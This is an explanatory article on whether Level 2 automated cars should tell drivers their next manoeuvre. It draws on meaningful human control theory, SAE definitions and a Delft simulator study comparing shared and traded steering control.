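# Telling drivers what an automated car is about to do, as a requirement for human control

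## Partly automated cars and the drivers who supervise them

A partly automated car steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road, steps in when necessary and stays responsible for the driving. It usually combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and a gap to the car in front, with lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. More capable products, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also change lanes and turn at junctions. In all these systems, software computes the car's path a little way ahead, and the driver has to judge whether that path is safe, often without having seen it. Car makers can show the path on a screen, announce it by voice or let the driver feel it through the steering wheel. Engineers, psychologists and regulators all have reason to ask whether a driver can be in control of the car without this information.

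### Who steers, who watches and who is responsible

The industry sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives itself wherever a person could). SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the scale, and the current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), known as J3016. Partial automation is Level 2, and its current one-line description begins "Driver support for steering AND speed, with continual driver supervision necessary", though SAE International warns that these short descriptions are not the definitions.

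The previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), gives a full definition. It divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and detecting objects and events and responding suitably to them. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed continuously under the conditions its maker designed it for. The driver completes the detection and response because the system cannot recognise or handle some events. Automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance are not on the scale because they intervene only momentarily.

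The 2021 edition of J3016 also lists the roles of the driver and the system at Level 2. The driver supervises, intervenes as necessary, decides when to switch the system on and off, and immediately takes over the whole driving task when necessary. The system steers, controls speed and disengages immediately when the driver asks. The list does not require the system to announce its next manoeuvre or call for help. But J3016 is a vocabulary, not a safety standard, so any such requirement would have to come from elsewhere.

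SAE International assigns these roles in a technical sense, not a legal one. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says more directly in its public chart *Levels of Automation* that the Level 2 driver is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle". A driver who neglects the road still has the driver's role under SAE's J3016, which assigns roles by how the system is designed, not by how people behave. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task under defined conditions. The person in the seat need not supervise it but must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction.

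A takeover request, which SAE International calls a "request to intervene", is an alert telling the driver to resume control. For example, a chime and a red message may tell the driver to resume steering because the system cannot handle the roadworks ahead. Level 2 cars may give similar alerts, but their drivers cannot count on getting one. SAE Update's *Driver distraction a major concern in semi-automated driving* (2022) describes research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers initiated the vast majority of transfers of control from Level 2 systems. The article presents this as an encouraging sign that drivers can recognise situations the systems handle badly. Some of those transfers were presumably routine, such as when leaving a motorway, but the finding still suggests that drivers supervising Level 2 systems rely mostly on their own reading of what the car is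 doing and only rarely on a prompt.

### Mode, limits and intent

To read the car correctly, a driver may need to know its mode, its limits and its intent.

The mode is the set of functions that are on at a given moment. It matters because J3016 assigns the level to the engaged feature, not to the car, so the driver's duties can change within one trip. Mode confusion is a wrong belief about the mode. For example, a driver brushes the wheel hard enough to switch lane centring off, does not notice, and lets the car drift towards the verge. To address this risk, the Level 2 principles of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade body of car makers, call for the system to convey its status at all times, so that the driver can reasonably tell whether it is engaged.

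A system's limits are the things it cannot do, or cannot do reliably. A driver who knows them can have calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. Such a driver relaxes a little on a dry, empty motorway and holds the wheel firmly where old and new lane markings overlap. Drivers often trust the system more than they should. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) draws on a workshop where eleven invited experts from research, industry and government discussed this problem. Meaningful human control is the principle that people should keep control of, and responsibility for, what an automated system does. The experts agreed that many drivers expect too much of Level 2 systems and that some do not know which mode the car is in, but their agreement does not show how common these problems are.

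A larger survey had similar results. Economist Enterprise, a research business, questioned more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries, and 30 per cent named misunderstanding or misuse of driving assistance as the leading cause of mobility safety problems, according to The Business Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety*. Two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. The survey collected opinions rather than crash counts, and the Italian brake maker Brembo paid for it.

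Intent here means the manoeuvre or path that the system has computed and will carry out unless someone intervenes. It implies no mental state. A driver closing on a slow lorry may know the car's mode (automatic lane changing is on) and one of its limits (it sometimes misses motorcycles), but not know whether it is about to brake or pull out. Clear status lights and a well-written manual would not help, because the car's next move depends on what the software has computed for this lorry and this gap in the traffic. What follows is about intent, and covers mode and limits only where they bear on it.

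The difference matters most in a silent failure, an error that the system does not detect and so cannot warn the driver about. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes such a crash in Jiangxi Province in October 2025. A Changan Qiyuan A07 in assisted mode failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane and hit it, killing three members of a family. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The official investigation named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes.

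If the software misses an obstacle, it will not issue a takeover request. A display of the car's planned actions would still show that the car is going to continue at the same speed, which in principle gives a driver who sees it a reason to brake. However, a distracted driver might not look at the display.

### One lane change, from sensor to steering wheel

Overtaking on a motorway shows where the car's plan arises and when the driver can first learn of it. Suppose the car comes up behind a lorry at 100 km/h, and the lorry is doing 80.

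1. Perception. Cameras, and on many cars radar, supply data from which software estimates the position of the lane markings, the lorry and the traffic in the next lane. The driver looks at the same road but cannot tell from it which vehicles the software has registered. If it has missed a motorcycle, the silent failure begins here, and every later step can work perfectly and still lead to a collision.
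2. Planning. The software predicts where the other vehicles will be over the next few seconds and compares the options: slow down behind the lorry, pull out now, or wait for a later gap. It selects one and computes a path with a time for each point along it. The intent now exists, but the car has not yet moved sideways, and unless the car sends an intent message the driver has no sign of it.
3. Signalling. The indicator starts to flash. The screen may show the new path as a line or an arrow, and a voice may announce the lane change.
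4. Steering. A controller compares the car's position with the planned path and calculates how far to turn the front wheels. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, used a simple version called a pure pursuit controller in their driving simulator; a controller of this type aims at a point on the path some distance ahead and steers along the arc that leads there. A motor applies the necessary torque, or turning force, and a driver with hands on the wheel can feel it.

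The car's own movement is a late and weak signal. A common mathematical description of a smooth lane change gives the sideways distance y after t seconds as

y(t) = d × [t/T − sin(2πt/T)/(2π)]

where d is the total sideways distance, T is the duration of the manoeuvre and the angle is in radians. Take a lane 3.5 metres wide and a lane change of five seconds. After one second the car has moved about 17 centimetres sideways, which is easy to mistake for a small correction within the lane, and has covered 28 metres of road. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and started in the middle of its lane, its side reaches the lane marking after about 1.8 seconds.

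Perception-response time is the interval between when a person could perceive a situation and when they start to respond. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* puts it at a fraction of a second in the best case, but notes that situations calling for thought can easily take tens of seconds. Checking a mirror, judging the speed of a car behind and deciding whether to overrule the system are closer to thought than to reflex. A driver who learns of the lane change only from the car's movement has less than two seconds before the car enters the next lane. A message two seconds before the wheel turns would roughly double the time available.

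The channels for announcing a manoeuvre differ in what they can convey. An indicator shows the driver and other road users the direction of the manoeuvre, but not the exact path or the reason. A screen can show the path, the target gap and the vehicles the software has detected, but the driver has to look away from the road to see it. Speech lets the driver keep watching the road and can include a reason ("slow lorry ahead"), but it takes time to say and understand. Torque on the steering wheel requires no looking or listening. However, it reaches only a driver whose hands are on the wheel, and it usually arrives with the manoeuvre itself unless the designers add a light push or vibration beforehand.

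### When driver and system both steer

If the driver sees the missed motorcycle and turns the wheel back, what the driver feels depends on how the makers have divided authority over the steering. George and colleagues compare two arrangements.

Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation apply force to the steering wheel at the same time, and the car follows the combined force. For example, if the system pulls gently to the left to overtake while the driver holds the wheel straight, the car stays more or less in its lane and the driver feels the pull. The driver can thus continuously feel through the wheel what the automation is about to do. The wheel also resists the driver when they want to do something different.

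Under traded control, either the driver or the automation steers at any given time. When the driver turns the wheel firmly to the right, the system's steering force drops away, and the driver steers alone until letting go. In the version that George and colleagues built, the automation gave up control once the driver's torque exceeded a threshold, and regained it gradually after the driver had eased off for more than a second. After taking over, the driver has no opposing force to overcome but can no longer feel the system's plan through the wheel. If the system still hasn't detected the motorcycle when it resumes steering, it may head for the same place again.

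The researchers deliberately kept both versions simple, leaving out features such as auditory warnings and takeover requests. Cars on sale may mix the two arrangements.

### Why the question has grown more pressing

An experienced driver can look at the traffic ahead and predict almost everything that a car will do if its system only follows the lane and keeps its distance. SAE Update (2022) described Level 2 systems in much the same terms, as technology for free-flowing traffic on motorway-type roads in fair weather. When such a system offered lane changes at the driver's command, the driver already knew that the change was coming.

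In products with navigation-assisted driving, the system rather than the driver starts the manoeuvre. The car follows a route, and on the way it changes lanes, takes exits and in some cases turns at junctions without a separate command for each. Vehicle rules have begun to treat these system-initiated manoeuvres as their own category. At a junction with three exits and a queue in one lane, the driver cannot tell from the road alone what the car will do next.

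Such systems are becoming common. *Guida autonoma, la Cina vieta i nomi ingannevoli dal 2027*, a September 2026 article from the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, reports that 70 per cent of new cars in China have combined steering and speed assistance, and over 30 per cent have navigation-assisted driving. In July 2026, Tesla was seeking approval to roll out its supervised system across Europe. The Business Times reported that a Swedish transport authority recommended a vote against approval unless Tesla disabled the software's ability to exceed legal speed limits. The objection concerns the car's planned speed rather than its path, but in both cases the supervising driver remains responsible for a choice the software makes.

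Some carmakers now let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, allows this under certain conditions and is already available in Greece, according to *Τα «επίπεδα» που θα αλλάξουν δραματικά τον τρόπο που οδηγάμε*, a guide to the SAE levels on the Greek motoring site Autotypos. A driver using it hands-free cannot feel the steering torque and has to learn of the next manoeuvre by eye or by ear.

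## Why supervision requires knowing the next move

Under J3016, the supervising driver has no right to know the car's next manoeuvre. The argument that drivers need this information rests largely on the theory of meaningful human control. Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have developed much of that theory, first for weapons and later for cars.

### Tracking and tracing

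*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. The principle already had wide support in the debate on autonomous weapons, but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed account of what it meant or how to design for it.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons, and would behave differently if those reasons or the relevant facts were different. A motorcycle in the next lane is a reason not to pull out. A car that tracks this reason stays behind the lorry while the motorcycle is there, and would pull out if the lane were free. Good results do not prove that a system is tracking reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have labelled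 a husky in the snow a wolf. Lane-change software could also work well for months by relying on some feature of the roads it uses, then fail on an unusual road where that feature is absent.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but do not feel responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap. The same gap can arise with a Level 2 car if its engineers know that it sometimes misses motorcycles but the driver, who is responsible on the road, does not know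 this.

Neither condition mentions the next manoeuvre or requires the knowledgeable person to be the driver. The relevant reasons may be those of designers or legislators. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the principle can be satisfied even when no operator directly controls the vehicle. A driverless taxi could therefore meet both conditions with its passengers asleep. The driver's knowledge becomes essential at Level 2 because the driver has to catch the system's errors.

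Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a matching duty not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult. They have in mind a pilot who inspects the cockpit systems before relying on them. They do not extend the duty to each manoeuvre, but the same reasoning applies, because a driver cannot check the car's plan without being told what it is.

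### Four properties and what an intent message adds

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned the two conditions into four properties that a design team can work on. They developed these by brainstorming across engineering, computer science, philosophy and design, so the properties are reasoned proposals, not experimental findings. In their view, a system that completely lacks any one of the four is not under meaningful human control, but a system that has all four may still fall short.

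The first property is an explicit moral operational design domain. Car makers already define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system can work, such as motorways in dry weather. The moral version adds the conditions in which it ought to work, given people's values and society's norms. An intent message cannot set this domain's boundary and can at most show the driver that the car is about to cross it, for example by exceeding the speed limit.

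The second property is that the human and the system have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a driver who believes the car has control while the car's software treats the driver as having it. They refer designers to methods for making people and machines predictable to each other, including deciding what to communicate and when. An intent message supports this property because it lets the driver compare the software's plan with their own. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also suggest that a system could use its behaviour to test whether the person is aware of its intentions before it commits to a decision. For example, a car could edge towards the lane marking and wait to see whether the driver resists.

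The third property is that people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Ability includes skill, information and time. An automated vehicle that alerts its driver to a danger only at the last second limits what the driver can do about it. An intent message gives the driver more information and time, but no more authority.

The fourth property is an explicit link between what the system does and the people who are responsible for it. People who make morally significant decisions should know at the time that they are responsible, and investigators should be able to find the human decisions behind any outcome. A message that asks the driver to confirm a lane change creates such a decision. An announcement that asks for no reply creates a weaker one, because the driver can let the manoeuvre happen by doing nothing. A stored record of the message would help investigators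 work out what the driver could have known, but not what the driver understood. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a Delft dissertation, reports simulator experiments in which data on driving behaviour could capture aspects of tracking, but tracing could not be inferred from behaviour alone.

### The argument in three premises

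The case for intent messages comes down to this:

1. A driver is responsible for a harm only if the driver was able to prevent it.
2. A driver can prevent a harm that the system is about to cause only by recognising the error in time.
3. A driver can recognise the error in time only if the system's plan is visible, audible or tangible before the car carries it out.

If all three premises are true, anyone who wants to hold the driver responsible for a manoeuvre has to give the driver access to the plan.

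Many writers accept that people are responsible for harm only if they could have prevented it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004, according to Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, that it is legitimate to blame someone for a bad outcome only if they could in some way predict and control it. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, likewise treat knowledge of the system and control over it as prerequisites. The law does not always require both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, while strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection. A driver might therefore have to pay for damage that they could not have prevented.

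Earlier choices also complicate the premise. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash and still be responsible for it, having chosen to drink. By the same reasoning, a driver who was reading a phone is responsible for a crash that an attentive driver would have prevented. It is harder to say the same of someone who switches on a system that changes lanes without notice. People know what alcohol does to driving, but a car buyer cannot test the car's lane changes in every gap and has to rely on the maker, much as a pilot relies on engineers and inspectors. Where users are not at fault, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven trace responsibility back to the people who designed, built or maintained the system. The premise therefore holds for moral blame if "able to prevent" includes what the driver could have done earlier.

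To supervise an automated car, a driver has to tell bad manoeuvres from good ones, so as to stop the bad ones and let the good ones proceed. A driver can avoid a bad lane change without recognising it, by leaving the function off or cancelling every manoeuvre, but cancelling every manoeuvre is not supervision. Road authorities can also remove some hazards altogether, for instance by giving automated vehicles separate lanes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that a person has meaningful control if the task amounts to pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on.

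The claim that drivers must see the car's plan to recognise its errors in time is the weakest of the three. Drivers recognise many errors, such as a slow drift towards the verge, from the road and the car's movement. The claim holds only where the driver cannot predict the manoeuvre from the traffic and would have too little time to respond once it begins.

### A time budget for one lane change

A simple sum expresses the second of those conditions:

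margin = notice given + time from first movement to crossing the lane line − driver's response time

Notice is the interval between the intent message and the first sideways movement. If the margin is positive, the driver begins to respond before the car enters the next lane. The figures below are illustrative rather than measured. They assume the car takes 1.5 seconds to reach the line, as it would in a lane change lasting a little over four seconds.

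| Notice given | Time to cross the line | Driver's response time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.5 s | 2.5 s | −1 s |
| 1 s | 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 0 s |
| 3 s | 1.5 s | 2.5 s | +2 s |
| 3 s | 1.5 s | 6 s | −1.5 s |

Without notice, the driver responds one second too late. One second of notice gives the driver just enough time, and three seconds leave two to spare. A driver who needs six seconds to respond, perhaps because they have to check the mirror twice, is too late even with three seconds of notice.

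This calculation overstates the margin for a driver who gets no message. It counts from the car's first sideways movement, but after half a second the car has moved only about 4 centimetres. If the driver notices the movement only then, the margin falls from −1 to −1.5 seconds. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to steer back.

Calvert and colleagues, drawing on work by Eriksson and Stanton, report that drivers take 2 to 26 seconds to take over from automation. Resuming driving is a different task from rejecting a lane change, so these figures cannot go directly into the table, but they indicate the scale of the problem. A driver who needs 26 seconds would require 24.5 seconds of notice, during which a car at 100 km/h covers 680 metres. Software that plans only a few seconds ahead cannot give that much notice, so intent messages do little for a driver who has stopped supervising,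 though they can help one who is already paying attention.

Early notice may also lead drivers to take the messages less seriously, because the software will sometimes cancel a lane change it has already announced. Traffic can change in three seconds, and longer notice will mean more cancellations.

### How an intent message differs from a warning

A system can warn the driver only about problems it detects, such as a missing lane marking, a failing sensor or a driver who is looking away. An intent message requires only a plan, so the system issues one for good and bad manoeuvres alike. For example, an arrow pointing left appears whether or not the next lane is free. If the software silently fails to detect a motorcycle in that lane, no warning appears, but a driver who sees both the motorcycle and the arrow has the information needed to recognise the error.

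Drivers would still miss some silent failures. Messages that announce only new manoeuvres don't help when the car's error is to continue as before, as in the Jiangxi crash. To catch these errors, drivers need a continuous display of the planned path and speed. If the steering controller is faulty, the display may show a sound path while the car departs from it.

An intent message demands more of the driver than a warning does. Warnings are rare and call for action, whereas most intent messages announce safe manoeuvres, and the driver has to check each one against the road to find the unsafe ones. Designers therefore need both warnings for the problems the system detects and intent messages for those it does not. NHTSA's defect investigators also consider whether drivers had adequate indication of what the car would do.

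### What to show the driver

Research on how people work with robots offers some guidance on what a message to the driver should contain. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a model for deciding what an automated agent should reveal. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what will happen next. The report's definition of transparency, reproduced in a slide presentation on the National Academies website, covers the operator's understanding of the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning.

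Chen, Barnes and colleagues describe the model's three levels, which translate readily to the overtaking example:

- Level 1 covers current actions and plans: "changing to the left lane in three seconds, behind the white van".
- Level 2 covers the reasoning: "slow lorry ahead, gap long enough".
- Level 3 covers the projected outcome: "past the lorry in fifteen seconds, car behind may need to slow down".

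These levels are separate from the SAE levels of driving automation. A Level 1 message is the simplest kind of intent message. Reasons and projections help the driver judge whether the car's plan is sound, and a stated reason may also show that the software is responding to the wrong thing, as the wolf classifier did.

Chen and colleagues report that operators performed better and found the agents more trustworthy as the agents became more transparent. The evidence comes from simulated military tasks, including some with a robot that supports an infantry squad. It supports showing plans to operators in general, but it cannot establish how much a driver can absorb at 100 km/h.

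In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) note from earlier studies that more information can raise trust but also workload, and that too much detail takes longer to process and can distract people from what is critical. In their own experiment, participants searched simulated buildings with a robot that recommended light or heavy armour and gave varying amounts of information with each recommendation. The researchers concluded that the team did best when the amount of information varied with the person's estimated trust and workload. The robot only advised, whereas a Level 2 car acts unless the driver stops it. Any time a driver spends reading an explanation adds to the response time. This favours showing the plan first and adding the reason only if the driver can take it in at a glance or by ear.

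Trust affects whether the driver looks at the message. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust guides people's reliance on automation when it is too complex to understand completely. They use "misuse" for inappropriate reliance and "disuse" for rejecting useful automation. Looking away during every lane change would be misuse, and cancelling every lane change out of suspicion would be disuse. They argue that trust should be based on information about the automation's purpose (what its makers built it for), its process (how it works) and its performance (how well it works).

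The two models therefore call for different displays. Chen's model concerns the upcoming manoeuvre. Lee and See's account also calls for information that applies for longer than one manoeuvre, such as a reminder that the system's makers did not design it for junctions, or a path line that fades where the lane markings are poor. Intent messages can help drivers calibrate their trust, because each one gives the driver a plan to compare with the road. But this experience can also mislead drivers, who may stop checking after several hundred sound lane changes even though the next one could be unsound. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, described research on the psychological processes behind trust calibration as rather scarce.

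### Can the driver simply override the car?

Drivers need advance notice of a brisk lane change because the opportunity to stop it by turning the wheel may pass before they recognise the need. They do not need notice of slow errors, which they have time to correct after the manoeuvre begins.

Makers could slow the manoeuvre down instead of announcing it. If the car took four seconds to reach the line, a driver with a response time of 2.5 seconds would have 1.5 seconds to spare without any message. But the whole lane change would then last about eleven seconds, and the driver would find the movement harder to notice, because the car would have moved less than 2 centimetres sideways after the first second.

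Calvert and colleagues distinguish access to the controls from meaningful control, and write that accident analyses show people in emergencies may have access without meaningful control. They also discuss the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The pilots had a full set of controls but did not know that a new automatic control system was installed, and they failed to counter it. Faulty sensors and poor design and testing also contributed, so the crashes do not isolate the effect of missing information, but they show that trained professionals at the controls can fail to correct a system they do not understand.

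Overriding the car without knowing what it is doing is also risky. A driver who feels the car swerve and pulls it back may steer into the debris the car was avoiding.

### Knowledge without authority

An intent message gives the driver no control over a manoeuvre if the car provides no easy way to refuse it, just as a bus passenger can watch the route on a screen without being able to change it. In the simulator study by George and colleagues, mismatched intentions and resistance at the wheel both reduced drivers' sense of meaningful control.

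This objection is sound, and the third property proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues already accounts for it. They adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver has too little authority if they can see the plan but not stop it, and too little ability if they learn of it too late to use the controls. So an intent message needs a quick means of refusal, such as a light push on the wheel or the indicator stalk, and must come early enough for the driver to use it.

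### Is the duty to supervise reasonable?

The most far-reaching objection is that people are poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point about industrial automation in 1983. Calvert and colleagues report a similar complaint from the crews of ships that hold their position automatically, who described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic". George and colleagues link the problem in cars to underload, in which drivers with too little to do become less vigilant and slower to react. The experts in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* saw a clear mismatch between what Level 2 and Level 3 systems require of drivers and what drivers can do.

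If supervising the car is too demanding for people, better messages may only make an unfair arrangement look fair. After a crash, the maker could point out that an arrow showing the car's next move was on the screen for three seconds. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against making people scapegoats for a system's failures, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for psychological and social data on whether drivers' duties are reasonable.

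Intent messages might ease the monitoring problem somewhat, because checking one announced lane change within the next three seconds is different from watching for an unspecified failure over an hour of motorway. Regular checks might also keep the driver involved, but they might equally become a chore or reassure the driver too much. In a proposition defended with his dissertation, Suryana argues that operators will go on feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Dutch doctoral candidates put such propositions forward for debate, so this is not a finding, but a calm and polished display could well make the situation seem less hazardous.

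The three premises do not answer this objection. They support the claim that a driver who is to be responsible for an unpredictable manoeuvre needs to know the plan in time. They do not establish that knowing the plan makes the driver fairly responsible, because attention, authority and sufficient time are also necessary. If experiments showed that attentive, well-informed drivers still missed many of the system's errors, responsibility under the tracing condition would fall on the makers and regulators who had assigned them the task. Makers could then withhold such manoeuvres from Level 2 cars or accept responsibility for them.

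## The Delft experiment on mismatched intentions

George and colleagues tested 24 drivers in a simulated car that steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, under haptic shared control and under traded control. They studied how the drivers' behaviour at the wheel related to their sense of control and responsibility. From the results they drew three guidelines for car makers, one of which is to tell the driver what the automation is about to do.

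### One silent failure in every automated drive

The drivers wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel with a motor that could push against their hands. Suryana, whose dissertation contains an earlier write-up of the same experiment, describes the route as a rural two-way road with straight and winding stretches. Cruise control kept the car at 50 km/h, and the drivers could only steer because they had no accelerator or brake. Nine vehicles travelled in the same direction at 40 km/h, so the drivers had to keep pulling out to pass and moving back in. Five other vehicles came the other way.

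The automation steered along a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand. In every automated drive, this path contained one error: the automation started to steer the car back into its own lane while it was still alongside a motorcyclist. The driver had to steer away to be sure of avoiding a collision. The motorcyclist's position changed from drive to drive, so drivers could not learn where the error would occur.

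After four practice drives, each driver completed nine experimental drives: one with manual steering, four with shared control and four with traded control. The automated drives were in random order. The researchers told the drivers to avoid collisions and to consider themselves responsible for safety, because the automation was imperfect and could fail.

These instructions, and a failure in each of the eight automated drives, probably kept the drivers unusually alert. The experiment therefore shows how attentive people handle an error, but it does not address the objection that people are poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail.

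### Ratings, open questions and measurements

After each automated drive, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five followed from the properties of meaningful human control, and the researchers added safety and trust because earlier work had shown that both can influence how drivers judge their control. The statement labelled "AV understood me" (AV stands for automated vehicle) measured whether drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. The one labelled "I understood AV" measured whether they felt they understood the car's behaviour, which is closer to whether they know what the car will do next.

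None of the statements covered whether the driver and the automation had intended the same thing. George and colleagues left this out because their automation followed a fixed path that did not depend on the driver. They could therefore detect mismatched intentions only indirectly, through the forces on the steering wheel and 14 open questions at the end. For each of the seven topics, drivers answered one question about a situation in which they had the feeling described and another about a situation in which they did not.

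The simulator also produced nine measurements from each automated drive, including the driver's reaction time, the conflict in steering torques and the highest torque the driver applied. Before the analysis, the researchers set out eight hypotheses about differences between the two control modes and 15 about links between a measurement and a rating. The data supported four of the eight but only one of the 15.

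### How the conflict measure works

Steering conflict is the central measurement, because it is the study's nearest equivalent to a disagreement over where the car should go. At any moment t it is

C(t) = −τ_H(t) × τ_A(t)

where τ_H is the driver's torque on the wheel and τ_A is the automation's torque, both in newton metres (Nm). Torque in one direction is positive and torque in the other is negative. If the two oppose each other, their product is negative and the minus sign makes the conflict positive. To reduce noise, the researchers counted only torques larger than 0.2 Nm.

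For example, suppose the driver turns the wheel to the left with +2 Nm while the automation pulls to the right with −1.5 Nm. The product is −3, so the conflict is 3. Other combinations show what the measure picks up:

| Driver's torque | Automation's torque | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +2 Nm | −1.5 Nm | Conflict of 3 |
| +4 Nm | −0.75 Nm | Conflict of 3 |
| +2 Nm | +1.5 Nm | No conflict, because both turn the same way |
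| +0.1 Nm | −1.5 Nm | Not counted, because the driver's torque is too small |

The measure can thus give the same value when the driver and the automation push equally hard as when one pushes hard against weak resistance from the other, though the two situations would feel quite different to the driver. It also cannot show why the driver is resisting. A driver who holds the wheel still while the automation starts to turn it also produces an opposing torque, perhaps without intending a different manoeuvre.

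The analysis averaged conflict over a whole drive. A conflict of 3 lasting two seconds adds as much to the average as a conflict of 0.3 lasting 20 seconds, so a brief struggle beside the motorcyclist can count the same as a long, mild disagreement about the car's position in its lane. George and colleagues recommend that future studies examine individual events, because the drivers' answers suggested that they judged the automation by particular moments.

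### Shared control against traded control

Drivers took longer to react to the failure under traded control than under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations (p < 0.001), and their peak torque was higher by 0.57 standard deviations (p < 0.001). George and colleagues interpret this as a sign that shared control keeps drivers more engaged and spares them forceful corrections. The two modes did not differ detectably in average conflict, in the smoothness of the car's path or in how far the car strayed from the recorded path.

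Some of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. In both modes, they started timing when the automation's torque began to change rapidly. Under shared control they stopped at the first sign of conflict, but under traded control they stopped when the automation's authority had fallen below a set level. The driver had to push to bring that authority down first, which may have added a little time. The finding that drivers took over more often under shared control has a similar weakness, because the researchers counted every new conflict in that mode as a takeover, even though the automation stayed engaged.

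Shared control also left more room for error. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. The shortest time to collision in each failure was 0.35 standard deviations lower under traded control than under shared control (p = 0.03). But in many drives the car was never on a collision course, which made the value infinite, and the researchers replaced such values with the 99th percentile of the finite ones. Suryana did not accept this result because it missed the stricter threshold he used to account for the number of hypotheses, though the gains in reaction time and peak torque met it.

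The drivers' ratings also favoured shared control. Suryana gives the following estimates, in which a negative number means a lower rating under traded control:

| Rating | Traded compared with shared control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient control | −1.03 | < 0.001 |
| AV understood me | −0.38 | 0.15 |
| I understood AV | −0.85 | < 0.001 |
| Working together | −0.79 | 0.004 |
| Responsible | −0.28 | 0.21 |
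| Safe | −1.17 | < 0.001 |
| Trust | −0.68 | 0.02 |

George and colleagues had no hypotheses about these ratings and treat the differences as exploratory. Still, the result for "I understood AV" is the closest the study comes to testing communicated intent, because under shared control the driver can feel the automation's pull throughout the drive. But shared control also lets the driver influence the path without a handover, and avoids the sudden changes in steering force that come with one. Drivers may have understood the car better because they could feel what it was about to do, or because automation that never stops steering is easier to predict.

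Drivers rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes. George and colleagues suggest that telling drivers they were responsible was enough to make them feel responsible, even where the system's limitations may have made that responsibility hard to fulfil. They connect this with a 2022 study by Beckers and colleagues, which found that people blame drivers of partially automated cars for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. If drivers blame themselves just as readily, their sense of responsibility is poor evidence that the arrangement is fair.

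### Conflict and the feeling of being understood

The data supported only one of the 15 hypotheses that linked a measurement to a rating, namely that drivers rated "AV understood me" lower when a drive had more conflict (β = −0.34, p = 0.001). If the statistical model used the raw ratings, one standard deviation more conflict corresponded to a rating about a third of a point lower on the ten-point scale. The model accounted for each driver's general tendency to rate high or low, the control mode and the other measurements.

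The result is unlikely to be a fluke of testing many hypotheses. Its p-value is below 0.0033, which is the usual threshold of 0.05 divided by the 15 hypotheses. The result also agrees with what drivers wrote about the car pushing against them.

The experiment does not show that conflict made drivers feel misunderstood. The researchers assigned the control modes at random, but the amount of conflict depended partly on the driver. Someone who felt misunderstood may have gripped the wheel harder and so created more conflict. A badly timed manoeuvre could also have caused both the conflict and the low rating.

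The car followed the same kind of recorded path for every driver and never adapted, so it did not actually understand any of them. George and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to make drivers feel understood. That is useful to a car maker, but it complicates the case for intent messages. A maker could weaken the automation's torque until conflict almost disappeared, and drivers might then feel better understood while knowing less about where the car was going.

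Conflict did not predict "I understood AV" (β = −0.13, p = 0.20), nor did any other measurement. With only 24 drivers, the study could easily have missed a weak link, and the slope was in the expected direction. The hypotheses concerned each slope separately, so the data do not show that conflict affects one kind of understanding more than the other. Still, an intent message is supposed to help the driver understand the car, and the confirmed result is about whether the car seemed to understand the driver.

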